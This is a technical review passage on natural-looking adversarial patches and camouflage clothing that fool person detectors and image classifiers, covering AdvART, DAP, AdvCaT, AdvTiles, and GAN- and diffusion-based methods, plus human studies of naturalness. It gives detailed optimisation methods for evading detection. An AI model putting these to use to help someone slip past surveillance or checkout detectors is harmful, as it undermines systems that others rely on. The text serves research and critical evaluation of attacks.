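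Style similarity can also help build the attack itself. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that attacks automatic check-outs. Its designers collected product images that the network was uncertain about, used style similarity to extract a common texture from them, and built the patch on that texture. The patch cut recognition accuracy on two shopping platforms, by 43.75% on JD and 40% on Taobao.

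### Pulling a patch towards one picture

A style loss does not constrain a patch's layout, so an attacker who wants one particular picture has to compare the patch with it position by position. Legitimate Adversarial Patches (Tan et al., 2021) was an early attempt to give person-hiding patches a recognisable subject. It trains cartoon-like patches in two stages to keep them natural and plausible.

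Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, start from a work of art $N$ and optimise the pixels of the patch $P$ against a detector, with a smoothness penalty and a similarity loss. They tried two similarity losses. One is the average squared difference between the pixels of $P$ and $N$. The other uses the cosine similarity, which treats the two images as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

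$$\cos(P,N)=\frac{P\cdot N}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert N\rVert}$$

Here $P\cdot N$ is the sum of the products of matching pixels, and $\lVert P\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values.

The squared-difference loss penalises a change in overall brightness, but the cosine loss does not. If a reference row has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, a copy at half the brightness (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) has an average squared difference of 0.125 but a cosine of exactly 1. The attacker can therefore darken or brighten the whole picture by a constant factor without changing the cosine loss. A uniform grey row still has a cosine of 0.71 with the reference, even though it contains no pattern.

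The cosine version worked better against YOLOv4-tiny, lowering its mean AP to 8.81, compared with 14 for the squared difference. Its patch also stayed closer to the artwork, with a structural similarity of 0.95 compared with 0.88, where 1 means identical.

However, the published objective cannot have produced this patch. It adds $8L_{\text{sim}}^2$ to the loss, where $L_{\text{sim}}=-\cos(P,N)$. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the optimiser would push the patch away from the artwork. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, a closely related method whose name stands for Dynamic Adversarial Patch, put the minus sign outside the square:

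$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\cos(P,N)^2$$

This does pull the patch towards the picture, and the AdvART code presumably did the same.

Both papers explain the square as a way to slow the similarity loss, which otherwise improves much faster than the attack loss. But squaring seems to have the opposite effect, because the gradient of $-\cos^2$ is $2\cos$ times that of $-\cos$, which makes it larger whenever the cosine exceeds 0.5. Even a patch of random pixels has a cosine of about 0.77 with a picture of medium brightness and contrast (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.25), because no pixel value is negative.

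The table gives mean AP on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, for patches optimised on the detector in each row. Without a patch the score would be 100, because both papers treat the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the ground truth.

| Detector | AdvART | DAP | Naturalistic Adversarial Patch | Patch of Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
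| YOLOv3 | 15.8 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 34.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 17.7 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.8 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

No natural-looking method performs best in every comparison. AdvART and DAP use nearly the same loss, yet their results differ from each other as much as either method's results differ from those of the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch.

The choice of picture may explain part of this. On YOLOv3-tiny, the mean AP was 6.5 for the DAP patch with a dog, 18.4 for one with a bicycle and 42.7 for one with a cat. AdvART's results for four artworks on YOLOv4-tiny varied less, from 9.9 to 15.1. An attacker can therefore strengthen the attack by trying many pictures, and a comparison based on one picture may reflect the picture more than the method.

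Twenty people scored the patches for naturalness from 0 to 100%. AdvART averaged 94.45%, the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch 47.75% and the patch of Thys and colleagues 15%. In photographs of one person wearing a T-shirt printed with AdvART, YOLOv4-tiny missed the wearer 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch.

Other papers control a patch's appearance in different ways. *MVPatch* (2023) uses a lightweight measure of visual similarity, and *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, by Wei, Yu and colleagues, converts a chosen input image into a patch. The appearance term in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* uses no reference. According to the paper, this term blends the patch into clothing textures, but its formula includes only the patch's own brightness, spread and smoothness.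 The paper suggests disguising the patch as a common pattern in future work.

### Creases

Because a T-shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, the designers of DAP added a crease transformation to the random changes of scale, rotation, light and noise. It picks a point on the patch and a direction, and moves every pixel along that direction by a distance multiplied by

$$m=1-\frac{\sin^2\theta\,\big[(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2\big]}{\text{width}^2+\text{height}^2}$$

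Here $(x_0,y_0)$ is the chosen point and $\theta$ is the angle between the chosen direction and the line from that point to the pixel. The numerator is the squared distance from the pixel to the crease line, so pixels on the line move furthest.

The formula mostly shifts the whole patch and bends it only slightly. If a crease runs down the middle of a square patch, the pixels at the sides still move 87.5% as far as those on the crease. Unlike a real fold, the formula never hides a strip of the pattern.

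Guesmi and colleagues then applied such deformations to the test images. On YOLOv3-tiny, mean AP rose from 10.0 to 69.2 with the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, but only from 6.5 to 15.4 with DAP. On Faster R-CNN, it rose from 42.5 to 75.1 with the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch and from 19.2 to 30.6 with DAP.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the methods, because only DAP had trained on creases. When the same researchers included noise, rotation and creases in the optimisation of a generator-based patch, it reached 29.8 on YOLOv3-tiny. DAP's two scores on that detector, 6.54 and 15.44, are also identical to those the paper reports for a larger and a smaller patch, so the rise may reflect the smaller size instead of the creases. The smaller size matches the standard setting of the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, so the undeformed DAP may be weaker than that patch on this detector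 at equal size.

In the physical test, a participant wore each printed T-shirt about three metres from a camera, moved around, deliberately wrinkled the cloth, and sometimes covered the patch with a hand. The paper reports a physical success rate of 65% for DAP against YOLOv3-tiny. Its table gives the share of missed detections that occurred while the patch was visible, which was 92% for DAP and 57% for the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch. This share is not a success rate, because it depends on how long the wearer kept the patch covered.

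### Camouflage from a few flat colours

An adversarial picture on the chest works only from the front. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, point out that repeating a picture such as a dog's head all over a shirt would cover more angles but look odd. Camouflage normally covers a whole garment, so they restricted the search to camouflage patterns, in a method called AdvCaT.

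The attacker first picks a few colours and scatters control points for each of them over the cloth. A pixel at position $x$ takes the colour $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$w_i=\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of that colour. Suppose a pixel is 1 unit from a green point and 2 from a brown one. With $\alpha=1$, it is green with a probability of 73%. With $\alpha=0.25$, the probability is 98%, and the cloth divides into nearly clean polygons around the points. Because the probabilities change gradually as a point moves, the attacker can compute a gradient for its position. An extra loss keeps control points of the same colour apart, so that the polygons do not become too small.

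AdvCaT gives each pixel one definite colour by sampling from that pixel's colour probabilities. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each colour's probability and picks the colour with the highest total, which selects each colour with exactly its assigned probability. During optimisation, a softened version of this choice mixes the colours slightly so that gradients can pass through it.

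Hu and colleagues then gave the optimiser some control over the random numbers. A setting called $\lambda$ (unrelated to AdvCam's) determines how much of each number the optimiser can adjust. At low values, the cloth looked like typical camouflage but the attack was weak. At 1, the attack was strong but the pattern looked strange, so they chose 0.7.

They rendered the clothes on a 3D model of a person. The flat pieces of a shirt lie apart on the texture map even where seams join them on the body, so stretching the map would drag colours from the back onto the front. They therefore built a second map that keeps neighbouring points on the shirt together, stretched that one, and looked up the colours in the original map.

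Ninety-three people rated how natural eight T-shirts looked in pictures, on a scale from 1 to 7. The AdvCaT shirt scored 4.89, and two shirts with common textures scored 6.08 and 5.05. The other adversarial shirts scored significantly lower than AdvCaT.

For the physical test, three actors wore the printed shirt and trousers and turned slowly in a circle 3 m from the camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 86% of frames, compared with 19% when the optimisation left out cloth deformations and 0% with random camouflage. The miss rate was similar indoors (86.5%) and outdoors (85.4%). A person counted as detected if a predicted box overlapped the true one by a tenth, instead of the usual half, which makes evasion harder. The miss rate stayed above 61.5% at distances of less than 4 m.

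Patterns made for one detector often failed on others. In digital tests, the pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 92% of the time on the closely related Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR, but at most 28% on YOLOv3.

### Learnable tiles

AdvCaT's optimiser has limited control over fine shapes because each control point it moves affects a whole region. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead assembles the cloth from a set of 76 tiles, each 64 pixels wide. The optimiser can shift a tile's patches of colour, sharpen their borders, make their outlines wavier and change their areas. It also learns a score for every tile at each place in the grid, adds random noise to the scores, and fills the place with the highest-scoring tile.

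Three extra losses keep the result looking like one fabric. They encourage many different tiles, matching shapes where tiles meet, and similar colours across the join.

In rendered images, the AdvTiles pattern hid people from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. The table gives digital success rates by simulated camera distance.

| Distance | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
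|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

At 9 m, AdvCaT did no better than random camouflage. AdvTiles still beat it, but its lead had shrunk from 79 points to 29. Part of the apparent success at long range is due to the detector missing more people at that distance, whatever they wear.

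The rendered AdvTiles pattern succeeded at least 95% of the time from every horizontal angle tested, while AdvCaT's success rate ranged from 20% at 45° to 77% from the side. When the camera looked down from 30°, AdvTiles succeeded 89% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also made the clothes and filmed them indoors and outdoors. The success rate was above 90% at most angles of a full turn. AdvCaT's rate varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues report these physical rates only by angle, so there are no physical results to compare with the distance results above. They call the pattern natural-looking but report no test with people, and the finer control that strengthens the attack could also have made the pattern look less like ordinary camouflage.

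### What each method fixes and what it leaves free

| Method | Fixed in advance | Left to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | Region, textures and colours of a style image | Where the textures fall within the region |
| AdvART, DAP | One picture | Small departures from the picture, and its overall brightness |
| AdvCaT | A few colours and camouflage-like regions | Positions of the regions, and part of the noise at their borders |
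| AdvTiles | A few colours and a family of tiles | Shapes within the tiles, and their arrangement |

AdvCam, AdvART and DAP include the intended look as a loss term with a weight chosen by the attacker, so the optimiser can depart from that look where doing so strengthens the attack enough. Removing DAP's similarity loss strengthened the attack, lowering YOLOv3-tiny's mean AP from 6.5 to 2.5, but turned the dog image into conspicuous noise. AdvCaT can't use colours outside its palette, but its $\lambda$ setting lets the attacker make a similar trade-off in the shapes.

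The camouflage methods also cover far more of the body, so it is hard to credit their success to the pattern. Wang and colleagues repeated several earlier patches over the whole outfit and tested them on YOLOv5. The success rate rose from 38% to 67% for the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch and from 41% to 95% for T-SEA, close to the 97.5% of AdvTiles. Coverage therefore accounts for much of the gain, although the results for random camouflage show that it is not enough by itself. The camouflage methods add a way to cover the whole body without the repeated, conspicuous motifs that those patches need.

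## Searching inside an image generator

An attacker can use a trained image generator to draw the patch instead of adding a loss term for appearance. She adjusts only the generator's latent code, not the pixels directly, so each candidate is an image the generator can make. Researchers call a generator used this way a generative prior.

### From pixels to codes

If $G$ is the generator and $z$ the latent code, the patch is $P=G(z)$. The attack loss is the same as for any other patch, but the attacker minimises it over $z$. The gradient passes back through the detector to the pixels as usual, and then through the generator:

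$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_i}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial z_k}$$

For each number $z_k$ in the code, the sum runs over every pixel value $P_i$, multiplying its effect on the loss by how much it changes when $z_k$ changes. Suppose brightening one pixel in a dog's ear would help the attack, but no number in the code can brighten it without changing the whole ear. The optimiser then has to either change the whole ear or leave that pixel as it is.

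*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021; not the Hu behind AdvCaT) introduced the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, which several of the comparisons above included. The method uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). Training a GAN involves a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The discriminator's feedback improves the generator until its output resembles the photographs. After training, the attacker needs only the generator.

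Their main generator, BigGAN, was trained on ImageNet. It takes 120 random numbers and a class, which they fixed as "dog". At each step they generated a dog image 128 pixels wide, pasted it onto people's clothes in photographs and took the detector's highest score for a person. They added a total-variation (TV) penalty with a weight of 0.1 to that score and used the gradient of the sum to update the 120 numbers.

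The picture has 49,152 pixel values, about 410 for each of the 120 numbers in the code. The low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues kept one number in 64 and still succeeded every time, but it didn't have to preserve a picture. Near any given code, the optimiser can change the picture in only 120 independent directions. If the pixel gradient pointed in a random direction, those 120 would capture about 5% of its length. Real gradients aren't random, so this is only a rough indication of how much attack strength the restriction can remove.

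### How far the code may stray

During training, BigGAN received only codes whose numbers came from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It need not produce a sensible picture from any other code. After every update, Hu and colleagues therefore force each number back into a fixed range:

$$z_k\leftarrow\min\big(\max(z_k,-\tau),\,\tau\big)$$

A small $\tau$ keeps the code near values the generator was trained on, and a large one lets the optimiser move further from them. To test the effect, ten people ranked the naturalness of five patches whose codes had different maximum values. The patches whose codes had larger maximum values looked less natural and attacked YOLOv4-tiny more strongly.

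Their usual limit, $\tau=50$, is very loose. In a code of 120 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest typically has an absolute value below 3. The limit also applies to each number separately, so it allows unlikely combinations. A typical code has a length of about $\sqrt{120}\approx11$, but even with $\tau=3$ the optimiser could push every number to the limit, giving a length of about 33. The limit therefore contributes little to the natural look of the published dogs, which may come more from the starting point, the smoothness penalty and the optimiser stopping before it moved too far.

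The patch's subject matter affected the attack as much as the code did. The table gives mean AP on INRIA pedestrian photographs for patches that Hu and colleagues optimised on the detector in each row.

| Detector | Dog | Other subject |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1 | 23.4 (bulbul, a songbird) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.0 | 12.6 (penguin) |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7 | 25.2 (peacock) |

Replacing BigGAN with a StyleGAN2 generator trained on anime faces gave three patches that scored between 34 and 40 on YOLOv4-tiny. These were still much stronger than a plain grey square, which scored 65.

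Results also depend on the random code the search starts from. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports three runs on YOLOv4-tiny, each from a different code. Their mean AP averaged 14.95 with a standard deviation of 4.44, so the 8.7 in the main table comes from a better run than usual.

A small code also limits how much expectation over transformation (EOT) can help. Hu and colleagues tested patches under rotation, shifts, creases, blur and occlusion combined. The patch optimised without these distortions scored 63.4 on YOLOv4-tiny, and one optimised with all of them scored 60.4, which is hardly better than the grey square on undistorted images. Optimising with blur or occlusion often produced unrealistic pictures, so they left both out of their other experiments. They suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain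 a patch that withstands all the distortions. Guesmi and colleagues later made the same criticism when they proposed their dog-picture patch, DAP.

### Flowers that change a label

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, attacked image classifiers with patches that look like flowers. They reasoned that since unaltered photographs sometimes fool classifiers, some natural-looking patches should do so reliably. To find them, they trained a GAN on 945 flower photographs from the web, froze it, and searched its input codes, each 128 numbers long.

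Each search starts from a random flower. The program cuts the flower out of its background, pastes it into the corner of a batch of images and computes a loss that rewards the chosen wrong label and penalises the true one. It then moves every number in the code by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss. If the attack does not succeed within 20 steps, the program starts again from another flower. This limit keeps every number within 0.2 of its starting value, so no separate bound is needed. The whole code moves at most 2.3 units, compared with a typical distance of 16 between two random codes.

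The small adjustments seem to matter. A flower that made WideResNet50 label 97% of the 100 search images "conch" did the same for 95.1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When Doan and colleagues pasted in 256 ordinary flower photographs, the error rate on 1,000 images, counting any wrong label, rose only from 21% to 30% and varied little between flowers. The successful flowers covered 10% to 20% of the image, a large area for a sticker.

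They also tried letting the optimiser change the generator's weights instead of searching its codes. The patches then needed to cover only 2% of the image, but they no longer looked like flowers. According to Doan and colleagues, an earlier GAN attack by Sharif and others produced noisy sunglasses for the same reason, because it trained the generator on feedback from the target network. It is therefore useful that *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, a 2022 review, puts attacks that use an already trained generator in a separate category.

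An attacker who has no gradients needs far fewer trials to search over a small code than over tens of thousands of pixel values. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) draws many codes around the current one, scores the resulting patches on the detector and uses the scores to estimate which way to move. The loss also includes a TV penalty and a classification term meant to keep the picture realistic.

### From GANs to diffusion models

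A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, engineers mix a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

and teach a network to predict the noise. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the photograph remains. To make a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually under the guidance of a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of these attacks, works on a compressed version of the picture. For an image 512 pixels wide, that version is an array of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

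A diffusion model lets an attacker adjust the starting noise, the vectors that represent the prompt, or a partly denoised picture. She has far more numbers to adjust than with a GAN that takes 120 numbers as input. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture, so she can compute how a change in either affects the result.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2025) starts with a finished patch that Stable Diffusion generates from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a car". At every step of the attack, the program adds noise to the patch up to the halfway level, removes it in three steps under the same prompt, and pastes the result onto people in photographs. The gradient of the detector's score passes back through the three denoising steps to the compressed patch.

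Denoising repairs some of the damage the attack does to the image. At half the full noise level, the noise hides fine detail but leaves the broad layout, so the model redraws the detail naturally. Below 30%, the images resembled those from the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch. Above 70%, the gradients nearly vanished, and the model drew attractive pictures regardless of the attack.

The patch also depends on the prompt for its natural look, which it lost when Lin and colleagues dropped the prompt after the first picture in one run on YOLOv4-tiny. That patch had a mean AP of 8.2, compared with 8.5 for a dog and 7.8 for a car when the prompt was kept, so keeping the prompt barely affected attack strength. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) describes another search in the compressed space of a pretrained diffusion model and reports competitive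 results on screen and in print.

### Passing gradients through the sampler

Each denoising step runs a large network, and computing a gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every run. The appendix to the published version of *Diffusion to Confusion* gives the memory use as 4.1 GB per step plus a fixed 6.2 GB. Three steps need about 18.5 GB, and five need 26.7 GB, which is more than the 24 GB on the researchers' graphics card.

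Their solution is the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous path with slope $f$. After reaching the finished patch, the program follows the path backwards and updates the gradient $a=dL/dx$ on the way:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

It recomputes what it needs, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. To save time, Lin's group also ran the sampler only once per pass through the 614 training photographs. They summed the gradients from all 614 with respect to the finished patch, then backpropagated the sum through the sampler once.

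With five denoising steps and 100 passes, the run took 8 hours 32 minutes with a standard memory-saving method, 2 hours 48 minutes with the adjoint method, and 14 minutes with the summed gradients. But with summed gradients the patch changes only once per pass, and with batches of 12 photographs it would change about 50 times as often.

*AdvLogo* starts from pure noise and changes two things. One is the Fourier transform of that noise, whose real and imaginary parts must each stay within a fixed distance of their original values. The other is the unconditional embedding, the vector that stands for an empty prompt. A sampler usually predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $C$ and once with the empty prompt $\Phi$, and combines the results:

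$$\epsilon=\epsilon_\Phi+\omega\,(\epsilon_C-\epsilon_\Phi)$$

With $\omega=7.5$, a common setting, this equals $7.5\,\epsilon_C-6.5\,\epsilon_\Phi$. Any change in the empty-prompt prediction is therefore multiplied by 6.5 and reversed in direction. This explains why the empty-prompt embedding controls the picture effectively, even though the method changes it only at the first denoising step and leaves the text embedding alone.

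The Fourier step is supposed to disturb the noise less than changing its values directly, because each Fourier number depends on every noise value. The disturbance is also smaller because of scale. In an array of 16,384 numbers, moving every Fourier component by a given amount changes each noise value by only about a hundredth of that amount. A fair comparison would have to change the noise by the same amount with both methods.

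To avoid computing the full gradient, *AdvLogo* treats the effect of all the steps after the first as a constant, which makes the chain rule inexact. The published derivation also wrongly merges a difference of two square roots into one root, $\sqrt{(\alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1})/\alpha_t}$. The quantity under this root is negative because $\alpha$ shrinks as the noise grows. The error does no harm if the approximation drops that term.

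### Letting the subject change

All of these attacks fix the subject with a class or a prompt. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) optimises the subject instead. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and converts each word into a vector, as any text-guided model does. It then adjusts the vector for "dog" using the gradient of the detector's score, which changes the picture from a dog to other subjects, such as a bird. The adjusted vector need not match any real word. This widens the search, but the attacker no longer controls what the patch shows.

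The method alternates between updating this vector and the starting noise, with 15 passes through the data for the vector and 200 for the noise. It updates the noise using only the sign of a running average of the gradients. Yan and colleagues describe the limit on the noise as clipping every value to between −0.2 and 0.2. Taken literally, this would change 84% of the values in fresh noise and reduce its standard deviation from 1 to about 0.19, making it very different from the noise that Stable Diffusion is designed to start from. The code presumably limits the change in each value instead.

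They also sample in 50 steps but don't explain how the gradient passes through them. By the memory estimate above, storing every step would take more than 200 GB, so they must use some shortcut.

The ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, is more informative than the main result. The table gives YOLOv3's AP on the INRIA test set.

| What the optimiser changed | Prompt | Patch width | AP |
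|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Dog | 256 pixels | 56.53 |
| Word vector | Dog at first | 256 pixels | 32.97 |
| Both | Dog at first | 256 pixels | 22.87 |
| Starting noise | Dog | 512 pixels | 24.24 |
| Starting noise | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 pixels | 25.35 |
| Starting noise | Cat stretching on a sunlit windowsill | 512 pixels | 53.88 |
| Starting noise | Sunflower field under a blue sky | 512 pixels | 60.11 |

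At 256 pixels, tuning the word vector as well as the noise improved the AP by 34 points. Doubling the width to 512 pixels while keeping the prompt fixed improved it by 32, which leaves the full method only 1.4 points ahead. Hu and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 4 points between random starts of their own method, so this gap could be chance. Yan and colleagues stress that their method wins even at the lower resolution, but they did not run it at 512 pixels, so the table doesn't show how much tuning the vector adds there.

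The gain from resolution more likely comes from the generator than from finer detail in what the detector sees. If a person 1.7 m tall fills the height of a 416-pixel image, a common input size for these detectors, a 40 cm patch is less than 100 pixels wide, so the detector cannot use the extra pixels of either version. Yan and colleagues note that diffusion models perform better at 512 pixels, and the larger size also gives the optimiser 16,384 noise values instead of 4,096. Tuning the word vector at 256 pixels may therefore help partly because it compensates for running the generator at an unsuitable size.

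The choice of prompt matters just as much. At 512 pixels, the four fixed prompts span 36 points, more than any difference between complete methods is likely to explain. There is no obvious rule for choosing a good prompt. The dog and astronaut prompts did well and the cat prompt did badly, but the cat prompt also describes a scene with a window, so the composition may matter more than the animal.

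These results also bear on *AdvLogo*'s idea that every subject has an adversarial region, such as a set of dogs or sunflowers that detectors miss. Lin and colleagues found that a generated patch with no optimisation lowered YOLOv3's mean AP to 71. The optimised sunflower field lowered it to 60, which is only modestly better, so this search did not find a strong sunflower patch, though one may exist.

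### Why a generator gives no guarantee

A generator constrains what the patch looks like, but not its spatial frequencies. Its pictures can contain pixel-level detail, such as fur, feathers and grass, and the optimiser can make the attack depend on that detail. A picture 512 pixels wide can hold 256 cycles across the patch, far more than the camera in the earlier example can record even from 2 m. Hu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and *Patch of Invisibility* all add a TV penalty, which would be unnecessary if the generator alone kept the patch smooth. *AdvLogo* and *Diff-NAT* give losses with no such penalty, only the detector's scores.

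The natural look isn't guaranteed either, because a generator produces some output for any code, including codes unlike those it was trained on. Each method has its own safeguard: the clip on a GAN's code, the 20 small steps of the flower attack, the fixed prompt and the limits on the noise. Loosening the clip, dropping the prompt and changing the generator's weights each led to less natural patches. The attacker therefore still decides how much of the natural look to give up, as when setting the weights on a loss term.

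A patch must also work after it is printed, which the generator was not trained to ensure. The table lists the results each paper reports for its own printed patches.

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Dog on a T-shirt, wearer about 2 m from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny | Detected 24% to 38% of the time indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors |
| Doan and colleagues | Printed flowers filmed with a phone, two classification tasks | Chosen wrong label in more than 90% of frames |
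| Lin and colleagues | Patches on T-shirts, two people about 2 m from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny | Mean AP of 23.3 indoors and 22.7 outdoors |
| Yan and colleagues | 40 cm prints worn by volunteers, four detectors | Example photographs, no rate |

The T-shirt results of Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues cannot be compared directly, because Hu's are the share of people detected and Lin's are AP scores. Neither group reports results for a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of the same subject, so part of the effect may come from having any large picture on the chest. In digital tests, Lin's unoptimised patch already lowered YOLOv4-tiny's mean AP to 64. Doan and colleagues printed their flower patches without correcting for the printer's colours. They varied distance, light and angle in their videos but do not break the 90% down by condition.

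The dog T-shirt worked much less well when its wearer turned away from the camera. In an outdoor test in the supplement by Hu's group, YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer 51% of the time from the front and 82% while the wearer turned. Distance is a harder test, because at 2 m the camera can record most of the detail in a patch. The Naturalistic Adversarial Patch usually failed in the outdoor test by Cheng and colleagues, which went up to 41 m. The 2026 photographs by Yan and colleagues show people whom the detectors missed in a variety of scenes, but they come without counts or distances, so they don't show whether the newer generators do better at long range.

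## What naturalness means and how it is measured

Researchers who make patches with an image generator usually claim the patches look natural. Only people can confirm this, and their answers depend on what they are asked.

### Three questions to put to people

Naturalness can mean realism, which is whether a pattern looks like a real image, or fit, which is whether it belongs where it is. People can judge realism from the patch alone, or from a photograph containing it, as in Duan and colleagues' test of AdvCam. To judge fit, they need to know the object or scene. An attacker in a public place also cares whether anyone notices the pattern without being told to look for one. Asking people about a patch draws their attention to it, so a test of noticing has to hide its purpose.

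A picture can look realistic but fit its setting badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, using ten pictures that attackers could use to disguise a pattern on a car. They showed the pictures in pairs to 28 people. Half chose the picture that looked more natural, and the other half chose the one that would look more natural attached to a car. The first group's top three were a flower, a bird and a cat, and the second group's were the cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu.

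How well a patch fits also depends on the scene around it. Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, pasted patches at the same position and size into different street scenes. In one scene the patches looked like advertising boards, in another they seemed to float in the sky, and in a third they sat oddly on the front of a building.

Attacks that aim to make software report a traffic sign where people see none fail if they look too much like a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied such attacks and asked 121 participants to judge their stealth and to answer the question "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" When an earlier attack included the word "STOP", 68% of participants saw a stop sign, so software that reports one there is hardly making an error.

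### The Physical Attack Naturalness study

Li and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that claimed to be natural or stealthy. The share making such claims rose from 7 of 22 papers up to 2019 to 13 of 26 from 2020 onwards. They found that 11 of the 20 papers reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people. Those five tests are hard to compare because they used different measures. According to the review's supplement, participants in one test said which object they recognised, those in another gave a score from 1 to 10, and those in a third ranked patches.

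To compare attacks under the same conditions, Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset with CARLA, a driving simulator. They rendered a car with two harmless finishes, one clean and one painted with an ordinary picture, and five from the attacks AdvCam, CAMOU, MeshAdv, UPC and DAS. They showed each finish against two backgrounds, by day and night, from eight directions, four camera heights and three distances, for a total of $7\times2\times2\times8\times4\times3=2{,}688$ images.

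Each of 126 people recruited on a university campus looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each image disappeared, they rated it from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). They were told to judge whether the picture was natural and beautiful in a physical setting. This wording mixes realism and fit with taste, so an ugly but ordinary car could get a lower rating.

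People's ratings of the same image varied a lot. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between images. It was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after they removed the ratings that agreed least with the rest, which raises agreement almost by definition. Averages over ten or more people are much steadier than single ratings, so they can still distinguish the attacks.

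The highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. The clean car averaged only 3.93, so 5 is not a realistic maximum for a simulated image. Li and colleagues base their main conclusion on the comparison with the clean car, but any picture on a car may lower its rating, so the painted car is the better control for the effect of the attack itself.

Replacing UPC's bird, AdvCam's Pikachu and DAS's smiley face with a cat modestly raised their naturalness ratings, by 8%, 6% and 5% respectively. The choice of network the attacker optimised against had no detectable effect. Viewing conditions mattered more, changing ratings by up to 35%. People gave higher ratings to cars that were farther away or in brighter light, while the background had no detectable effect.

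The camera angle also affected the ratings, but the best angle is unclear. The paper gives a pitch of 0° and a yaw of 90°, but the supplement lists no pitch of 0°. If the paper swapped the two labels, the best view was from directly overhead. The classifier that Li and colleagues used to measure attack strength failed to recognise even clean cars from there, so a high rating at that angle would be of little use to an attacker.

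Viewing conditions could change which of two attacks looked more natural. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 m and from some directions. Photographs taken from one favourable position can therefore lead to a misleading conclusion, even if the question and raters stay the same. Li and colleagues suggest rating ten images per pattern, covering two camera heights and five directions.

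In the eye-tracking data, ratings were lower when people's gaze was more concentrated and when it rested more on the car. Li and colleagues propose designing patterns that draw the eye away. However, a strange pattern may cause both the staring and the low rating, so the correlation does not show that gaze affects ratings. DAS, which was designed to escape human attention, produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

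### Votes and benign controls

To evaluate Diff-NAT, Yan and colleagues showed 45 people 16 patches, six of their own and ten from other methods, and asked each person to choose the four that looked most natural. Their patch made against YOLOv3 was chosen by 34 of the 45 people (75.56%), and the two runners-up by 17 each (37.78%).

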